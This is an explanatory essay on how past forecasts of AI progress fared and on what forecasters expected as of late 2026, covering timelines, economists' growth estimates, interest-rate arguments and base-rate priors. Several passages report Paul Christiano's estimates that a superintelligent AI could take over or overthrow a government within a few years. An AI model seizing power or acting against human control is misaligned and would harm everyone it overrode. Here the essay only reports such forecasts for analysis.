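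Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This clustering suggests that many people choose a date soon enough to interest readers but late enough to avoid embarrassment if they are wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's, but AI Impacts later traced that result to a mistake in reading their spreadsheet.

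Past failed forecasts do not show that people always expect human-level AI too soon. Because it has not yet arrived, every forecast whose date has passed was too early, and none can yet have proved too late. Even if forecasters were equally likely to err in either direction, the only errors on record so far would be forecasts that were too early.

Solar power is the standard example of the opposite mistake. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030, a level the world passed in 2016. The projection implied growth of about 12% a year, but actual growth was about 40%. The agency presents such projections as scenarios based on government policies, not as forecasts, which excuses part of the miss but not repeating it. For years, the agency's reports kept showing annual installations levelling off while actual installations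 continued to climb.

### Experts against trend lines

If experts can be this wrong about a technology with decades of data, a simple formula might do better. Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues tested this in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021). They took experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies and made rival forecasts by applying simple models to past data. Some models assumed that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, and others that it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The researchers compared both kinds of forecast with actual costs in 2019.

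The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer to it. One likely reason is that extending a trend doesn't require knowing where the next improvement will come from. An engineer who knows the obstacles to a cheaper solar panel still can't list the inventions that will remove them. Another likely reason is that the width of a model's range can be based on how far costs have strayed from the trend in the past, whereas people tend to make their ranges too narrow.

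But the models also underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this was because government policies and markets had changed the whole energy sector, which made the trends steeper. For example, if a technology's cost has been falling by 10% a year and subsidies make it fall by 20% a year, then ten years later it will be 11% of its starting level. The old trend would have predicted 35%, and an expert who expected the decline to slow to 5% a year would have predicted 60%. The trend's forecast is about three times too high, but still much closer than the expert's.

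Predicting cost from production instead of time still requires someone to forecast production. If solar panels get a quarter cheaper with each doubling of capacity, the International Energy Agency's capacity projection implied that their cost would fall to about 38% of its 2009 level by 2030. Capacity reached the level projected for 2030 14 years early, and by the same rule the cost would have fallen that far by then too.

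### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 169 people for a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

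Four of those were about AI. Three asked how well language models would do on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding long texts (QuALITY). The fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The forecasters had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

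| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A single outcome with a probability of 2.3% is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since such outcomes should happen about once in 43 tries. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' chance of being this surprised by all four would be about 1 in 30,000. But anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong on all four questions, so the table shows something closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

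The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.6 million, sixty times the actual amount. The experts had been less wrong than the superforecasters about AI but were more wrong about climate technology, and across all the questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

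Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that predicted no change or a rule that extended the current trend. Both rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their views about the rest of the century. It had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose long-term views to trust. It has since set up a regular panel of AI experts, and in a 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, it says recent test results suggest that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

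A forecast can also fail even when most of its parts are right. Ajeya Cotra's well-known 2020 model estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to train a transformative AI. In a retrospective quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the blogger Scott Alexander found that Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual improvement makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient, while 200% makes them 243 times as efficient. Cotra had said she was least sure about this part of the model, and she had based her rate mainly on a study of an image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy gains.

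### Forecasting 2025

Forecasters who had watched the language models improve did better a few years later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025:

| Measure | End of 2024 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
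| Hacking contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The high forecast may have missed more because of flaws in the test than because of the limits of AI. The Decoder reported that OpenAI audited 138 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems in early 2026 and found that at least 59% of them had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the test, so a model that solved every problem might have scored only about 84%, below the median forecast of 88%.

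The two forecasts at the bottom of the table missed by much more, and in opposite directions. The survey gave people an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion for revenue, but Epoch AI points out that this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion. On public concern, respondents expected AI to become a political issue sooner than it did.

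The organisers recruited these forecasters mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Such an unusual group's good results on tests don't show that experts in general had learned from earlier mistakes. The half with the earliest dates were about as accurate as the rest, so the survey didn't show that they were right either.

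### Grading AI 2027

The most detailed forecast of rapid change is *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI could take over AI research during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in early 2026, compares the first part of the scenario with what happened.

For each numerical prediction, it divided the actual pace of change by the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had SWE-bench Verified scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace. But OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Overall, the actual pace of change was about 65% of the scenario's.

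At that pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would take 32, and the 33 months to the end of that year would take 51. The scenario's takeoff, from AI that does all the coding to superintelligence, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expects growth in companies' computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for this moves the takeoff to mid-2028 to mid-2030. The group uses this calculation to complement its other forecasting methods.

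The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep them from dominating the result. The median of the individual predictions is 84%, which would put the start of the takeoff in the spring of 2027. The result for METR's time horizons at 80% reliability also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. They grew at 1.04 times the pace that the group's model implied, but at only 0.66 times the pace of its published curve, because that curve contained an error.

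The low grade for AI's help with research also needs care, because part of the shortfall comes from a wrong starting point and isn't evidence about how fast things changed afterwards. The group had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, before METR's trial found that it was slowing experienced programmers down. By late 2025, the group thought AI was helping about as much as the scenario had assumed at the start.

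The scenario's descriptions were more accurate than its numbers. It predicted agents that were impressive in demonstrations, unreliable in practice and still useful to programmers. But it overestimated the leading company's advantage, putting it three to nine months ahead of its rivals when the real gap seemed to be two months at most. The group graded its own work, but it published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, so readers can check whether the grading was too lenient.

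Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted human-level AI by 2027, has been graded only roughly. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of its main predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong one was that openly available models would fade away.

### Do the errors lean one way?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on AI tests. The 2022 forecasts were far too low, the 2025 survey's were slightly too low on balance, and the Forecasting Research Institute still thinks its experts' forecasts are too low. *AI 2027* is the exception, since it predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Part of the underestimation may come from how organisers pick questions. They like tests that current models fail, and people tend to forecast low scores on tests that look hard.

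Forecasters have not consistently underestimated AI's effects on the world. AI revenue grew faster than people expected, but public concern grew more slowly. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the *AI 2027* scenario, although its revenue was ahead of the scenario. This fits Wise's old finding that people foresee technologies better than their effects. Effects also depend on customers, rivals and governments, and there is usually less past data to extrapolate from. Past underestimates of AI's test scores therefore justify raising forecasts of next year's scores, but give much less reason to raise forecasts of economic growth.

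Forecasters have tended to underestimate technologies that were already improving steadily and that factories could make in huge numbers, such as chips and solar panels. They have overestimated technologies that nobody had yet made work cheaply, such as hibernation, carbon capture and, in 1965, thinking machines. This pattern was found in hindsight in a handful of cases, and aircraft are an exception, since their steady improvement stalled around 1970. If the pattern holds, forecasters may now underestimate AI, which has moved into the first group since 1965, and overestimate robots that can build factories, which are still in the second.

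### Forecasting an acceleration

Nearly all these forecasts were about how far something would get by a certain date. Very few people have forecast a change in pace in a form that anyone can score. One attempt is METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI or AI forecasting.

In the survey, experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be a threefold acceleration. For example, if effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, it grew a millionfold overall, and matching that in two years would take thousandfold growth each year. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

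METR then asked how their forecasts would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%, but the experts' estimate barely changed, to 20.5%. AI beating people at day-long research problems wouldn't have changed either group's forecast much, since many already expected that by 2027. But the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

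The choice of baseline makes this threshold easier to reach than it sounds. Epoch AI found that scores on its capabilities index rose about 1.9 times as fast after April 2024 as before, and METR estimates that progress in Anthropic's models has since sped up by another factor of about 1.9. Multiplying the two gives about 3.6 times the pace before April 2024. Using the public index's later speed-up of about 1.1 instead gives only about 2.1 times. Both results are rough because they combine estimates from different sets of models. To meet the threshold, the faster pace would also have to last for two years.

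The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. METR asked about catastrophes on the scale of COVID and about world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% for every such event, while the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration in AI, but the gap remained. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI could do nearly everything people can. Superforecasters disagreed with one another about this. They also doubted that even such an AI would cause disasters or huge changes in energy use, because they expected technical and physical barriers and human intervention to limit its effects.

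With so few participants, the medians could easily have come out differently. Superforecasters were badly wrong about AI in 2022, which is a reason to distrust their 8%. But the experts' much larger errors on hydrogen and carbon capture suggest that people who know a technology well can be too quick to expect it to change the physical world. The question about acceleration resolves at the end of 2028.

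## What do forecasters now expect, and why do they differ?

The experts in METR's 2025 survey typically thought a threefold acceleration was unlikely before 2029. By November 2026, some prominent forecasters thought AI would probably take over its own research in 2027. Large expert panels, last surveyed before the autumn, expected human-level AI around the middle of the century.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after METR's report on Anthropic, forecasts when AI will reach two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, at which point a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, harder milestone is AI that beats top experts at virtually every task and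 can therefore automate all white-collar work.

Others forecast similar milestones. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay that predates METR's report, estimates the chance that AI will fully automate AI research. At METR, Kwa built a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model with eight adjustable numbers. Paul Christiano, now a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave his views in lectures and on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Patel's summary of those views.

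Most other forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has separate questions for "weakly general" and fully general AI. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports a new estimate by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Patel gives his forecast in an essay that The Long Game quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. The Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

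| Forecaster | Date | Event | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, as Patel summarises him | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | No slowing down | One in three within a year |
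| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | None stated | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Redwood Research | Before November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | None stated | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Legg | Late 2026 | AGI | None stated | 65% by 2028 |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | Weakly general AI | None | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | General AI | None | Median November 2030 |
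| Patel | 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | None stated | By 2030 |
| Kwa | February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | None stated | About 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI | AGI arrives before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | AGI arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | No major disruption to science | 50% by 2047 |

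### Six routes to 2027

By METR's estimates, Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but would be improving only 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. Lifland and colleagues attribute the ratio between these rates, a speed-up of about 1.7 times, to AI. They calculate that this speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, they had judged events to be moving at only 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

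The figure surprised the forecasters. Each of them runs the group's model with his own assumptions, and those of Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, are the most aggressive. Less than three months earlier, even his version had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. He had thought there was an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. Both now expect one in 2027.

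They reached the new dates in six ways:

| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI gets better at choosing research ideas at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The productivity gain that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation keeps changing as it has recently | Late 2027 |
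| Uplift per index point | Each extra point on the capabilities index helps research by more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered simulations | The group's own model is right, and AI now speeds up progress 1.7-fold | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at deciding which ideas and experiments are worth trying. Many forecasters think it is the main advantage human researchers still have over AI. The first method extends the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line and assumes that AI doesn't speed up progress any further. It still gives a date in 2027, because the recent rate of improvement is well above the historical rate.

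The labour method resembles a simpler calculation in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It starts with uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. It subtracts 1, since an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and the remainder's doubling time at five months. He estimated that a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI once uplift reached 20. The remainder must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

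Starting with an uplift of 4 instead, as Anthropic's staff had reported in the spring, brings the date forward by only eight months. Using a doubling time of ten months pushes it back to early 2030. For this method, how fast uplift is growing matters more than how large it is. Staff surveys can help measure that growth even if everyone exaggerates, as long as they always exaggerate by about the same amount.

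For the last method, Lifland and colleagues ran their model many times and kept only the simulated histories in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In the typical remaining history, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September, which helps explain why the method gives such an early date. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later, because in most of the remaining histories the speed-up had grown more steeply than that.

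Between those two figures, AI's addition to the old pace grows from 20% to 70% in six months. If it grew by the same proportion again, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast as the old pace by May 2027. But at the bottom of METR's range, AI's part would be only about 1.23, barely above the figure for May, so there would be almost no trend to extend.

Most of the six methods depend on measurements or staff reports from Anthropic over about a year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Also, when something happens that a model gave a very low probability, the model or the measurement may be wrong, but filtering treats both as correct and the event as one of the model's rare outcomes. The group looked for mistakes in the model but couldn't draw strong conclusions.

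### Cotra's year and Christiano's one in three

Cotra reached an even more dramatic result from METR's report, superintelligence within a year, by naively extending a compounding speedup in AI research. She doubts that hiring any number of people would have sped up Anthropic's research as much as AI has. She reasons that AI has to help researchers more and more just to maintain the present pace, and that progress speeds up again if AI improves faster than that.

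Cotra herself calls this extrapolation naive, and she hadn't seen the unredacted report when she made it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Her result also requires the compounding to continue, which is the point in dispute, and a year of faster progress at one company isn't enough evidence to settle it.

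Christiano draws on mathematics as well as METR's report. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than mathematicians had in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He accepts that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts far more money, and AI companies are trying hard to automate it. The comparison is weakest where results take longest to check. A computer can verify a proof in hours, while researchers may need months to learn whether a change to pre-training helped.

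Christiano also gives probabilities of disaster, which differ from forecasts of when AI will reach a certain ability. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as fast as they can. He gives no date for that estimate. In the lectures, he said there was a high risk of a takeover within three years and a material risk within 6 to 18 months. These are his own views, not OpenAI's.

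These forecasters' views are also not independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's essay before she published it, and Cotra is married to Christiano, according to Mother Jones. The magazine also reports that most people in AI safety still think the most extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

A paper from September 2026 is more cautious than the forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027. It has more than twenty authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Pachocki and Clark can see evidence that outsiders can't, but they also work for companies that benefit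 if investors expect rapid progress.

### Dates that depend on the question

AI Impacts found that the wording of a question can shift forecasts by decades. It asked some researchers when machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. It asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their forecast reached 50% 69 years later, in 2116, even though an occupation is just a collection of tasks. People apparently imagine something different when they think about whole jobs.

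Of the two Metaculus questions, only the one on fully general AI requires a system that can, among other things, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, so its date depends on robots as well as software. The median answer to a third question is that the first superintelligence will come 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for fully general AI. Adding medians is crude, and only 357 people answered the third question, but the order makes sense if machines surpass people at thinking before they can do physical tasks like assembling the car.

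Comparing forecasts that assume different conditions can hide real disagreement or suggest disagreement where there is none. Suppose Alice gives a 60% chance to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows development down, and a 30% chance to a slowdown that would rule it out. Her unconditional forecast is then 42%. Bob, who gives 42% without mentioning a condition, may seem more sceptical than Alice even though their overall forecasts are the same.

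The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are conditional in a different way. Its panellists typically gave an 80% chance that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the experts' median of 2050 applies only if that happens. An expert who gave both typical answers would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%. The institute's definition is also demanding, since the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That standard is closer to the AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone than to an AI that is superhuman only at AI research.

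The two groups still disagree by more than the wording of their milestones can explain. The AI Futures Project's members put the chance of reaching their milestone before 2028 at 35–65%, while the institute's typical expert gives a similar milestone about a 40% chance by 2050.

### Old evidence and hidden evidence

Forecasts can change a lot in a few months. In October 2025, the median date on Metaculus was October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI. By June 2026, the date for weakly general AI had moved later, to June 2028, while the date for general AI had hardly changed, at February 2033. By late October 2026, the dates were September 2027 and November 2030. The date for general AI had moved more than two years earlier in four months, before METR published its report.

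Many people on such sites never update their forecasts, which probably keeps the median from moving even faster. The combined forecast gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Either some forecasts were out of date or some people thought an existing AI would qualify once somebody checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered in the spring and the researchers in AI Impacts' survey answered in 2023, so neither group had seen the evidence that persuaded the AI Futures Project.

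New evidence surprises some forecasters more than others. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the AI researcher whose rule Kwa used, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's result didn't surprise Mowshowitz, because AI companies had been saying much the same for months. He thinks some people who ignored the companies are now overreacting to make up for it. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

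Forecasters also differ because they look at different kinds of work. Redwood Research found that on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer than on METR's tests. It had expected a factor of about four. Partly for this reason, it doubled its estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to about 30%. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, it thought horizons were two or three times shorter than on METR's tests, and it saw no sign that this gap was growing rapidly. Naam, using figures from OpenAI and Google, estimates that the gap is more than thirtyfold and widening. Someone who thinks AI research mostly resembles the easily checked tasks will expect it to be automated much sooner than someone who relies on Naam's figures.

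### Is AI research the last obstacle?

Forecasters who accept the same measurements can still disagree about the feedback loop. METR (2026) warned in January that the AI Futures Project's dates depend heavily on how quickly the growth of time horizons accelerates, which there is little data on. Kwa based his simpler model on theirs, but in February it predicted that AI research wouldn't be 99% automated until about 2032. The AI Futures Project has since started using uplift and revenue as well as time horizons, and in August it found that all three gave similar dates for automated coding. But Lifland still thought there was a 10% chance that AI would take over coding by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it wouldn't until after October 2070.

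The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article, but in Tadepalli (2026), *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, he argues that they are evidence only about the automation of AI research. He objects to the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything. The AI Futures Project treats this step as one more research problem, which a superhuman researcher would solve quickly, but people who expect slow progress usually deny this. An AI that could design any training method might still lack data on how to run a hospital or negotiate a merger, and it would have to wait for someone to collect that data.

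METR didn't study that step, so its report can't settle the dispute. Tadepalli thinks such a bottleneck is plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position. He also suspects that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from more computing power for experiments, a possibility that METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out. If so, progress could return to a slower pace when the supply of chips stops growing so quickly.

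His first objection counts much more against the 35–65% forecast than against the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher. Someone could accept that AI will take over AI research in 2027 and still expect it to need many years to learn everyone else's job.

### What economists expect for growth

Economists often expect AI to have much smaller effects than other forecasters do. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that within ten years, companies would profitably use AI for about 4.6% of the economy's tasks and save an average of about 14% on each. Together, these figures imply a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. Researchers at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated in *Miracle or Myth?* (2024) that AI would add between 0.25 and 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth in the United States. Over ten years, that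 adds up to about 2.5% to 6%, or four to nine times Acemoglu's figure. In 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecast that AI would raise American output by 1.5% by 2035.

These forecasts start from the tasks that AI could help with when the economists wrote. They are reasonable estimates of what companies might gain by adopting that kind of AI, but they leave out AI that learns to do the remaining tasks or speeds up research. If AI did half of all tasks instead of 4.6%, with the same savings, Acemoglu's method would give a productivity gain of about 7%. Explosive growth would require AI to keep producing gains of that size several times a year.

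Forecasters who assume AGI will arrive still don't usually expect explosive growth. On Metaculus, the median of 35 forecasts for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year. At that rate, output doubles in just under ten years, instead of the usual 20 to 30. The upper quartile is 11.6%, far below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. On another question, the median forecast for the share of Americans with jobs at that point is about 40%, compared with roughly 60% now. These forecasters apparently expect AI to replace many workers without causing explosive growth. With so few forecasters, a handful of new answers could change either figure.

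There may be too few people who can check AI's work. Scientists already have more and more AI-generated results to verify and interpret, according to Inc. Russia. But Christiano's worst outcome could happen regardless, because an AI could overthrow a government before it had raised anyone's income.

### What interest rates imply

Investors reveal their expectations about growth when they lend money. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. If most people expected this, lenders could charge much higher interest. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish use this reasoning to test whether investors expect transformative AI. They point out that people who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save. Inflation-adjusted long-term interest rates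 should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to go very well or very badly.

A simple version of their model shows the size of the effect. It assumes that savers care equally about every 1% change in their income and value next year 1% less than this year. If they are sure that incomes will grow by 2% a year, the ten-year interest rate is about 3%. If they see a 20% chance that incomes will grow by 22% a year for the decade, the rate rises to 4.9%. The increase is modest because a bond's payment is worth most to savers if growth is slow and they are poorer. If they instead see a 20% chance that everyone will die before the bond is due, the rate rises to about 5.3%.

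In January 2023, the same three economists argued that long-term interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI within thirty years. They thought this was a reason to doubt short timelines, since investors have a lot of money at stake. Later evidence also suggests that investors weren't expecting it. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term American bond yields fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024.

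The argument assumes that the people who buy bonds expect to share in the growth. If nearly all the gains went to the owners of a few AI companies, everyone else would have no reason to borrow in expectation of being richer. Workers who feared losing their jobs might save more, which would push interest rates down even as AI improved. So falling bond yields are hard to reconcile with widely shared explosive growth, but they could fit a future in which AI replaces workers quickly.

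Investors may also have overlooked the possibility. Someone who bets on higher interest rates makes money only when other investors change their minds, and could run out of money while waiting. If the bet is on human extinction, the winnings are useless. An investor could instead borrow and spend more today, but few people would take out a large loan because of one forecast.

Rates also depend on inflation risks and government borrowing, so a rise wouldn't prove that investors had started to expect explosive growth. The test works best against the claim that everyone already expects it. It is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic will have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, because bond buyers can be right about the economy over the next thirty years without knowing whether that will happen.

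## How much weight should a fast scenario get?

Investors, economists and the AI Futures Project disagree so widely that some of them must be badly wrong. Nobody can yet tell which, but a forecaster can weight each view and adjust the weights as evidence comes in. The starting weights often come from base rates, which depend on which period of the past the forecaster looks at.

### Choosing a reference class

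Growth in the leading economies hasn't jumped in the last 70 years, so a forecaster who uses that period as the reference class will assign a low probability to an acceleration.

The last 10,000 years look very different. Davidson finds that annual growth in world output first passed 0.03% in about 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took 6,400 years and the second about 500. He writes that naively extending this trend puts 30% growth within a few decades. But the pattern has already failed once, since a third rise shortened by the same proportion would have taken about forty years and brought 30% growth by the 1940s.

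Davidson gives more weight to the recent record for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and more to the long record for later in the century. From the two records alone, he would neither rule out explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently expect it. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* defends using the long record by citing the finding by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people can forecast better by setting aside the details of a case. But the commenter makes this claim only for the immediate future, where Davidson trusts the long record least.

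Past claims that a revolution was imminent form a third reference class. Many of them failed, which is a good reason to distrust a confident claim that comes without evidence. But these failures are weak evidence about the event itself, because until it happens, every prediction whose date has passed will have been too early.

### Counting the years without AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, offers a more systematic way to estimate a probability from a record of failure. He asks what someone should have believed about AGI at the end of 2020 if they knew how much effort had gone into AI research and that nobody had yet succeeded, but nothing about how close researchers were to building it.

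He starts with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used for sunrises. If the sun has risen every day for *N* days, the rule gives a probability of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2) that it will rise tomorrow. This is like adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. AI research began in 1956, so by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

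That is too high, because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. Davidson therefore uses a more general formula:

chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Here *N* is no longer a number of days. The chance of success on the very first trial is 1/*N*, *n* is the number of failures so far, and *v* controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson usually sets *v* to 1. With one trial per year, the formula gives:

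| Chance in the first year of research | Chance in the next year, after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,064 | 1.5% |

He chooses the first number by looking at several reference classes. One is a list of 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers eventually reached, in a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, so he adjusts for them. Another is notable open conjectures in mathematics, each of which has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year, though proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. He settles on about 1/300 and calls all the arguments for it fairly weak.

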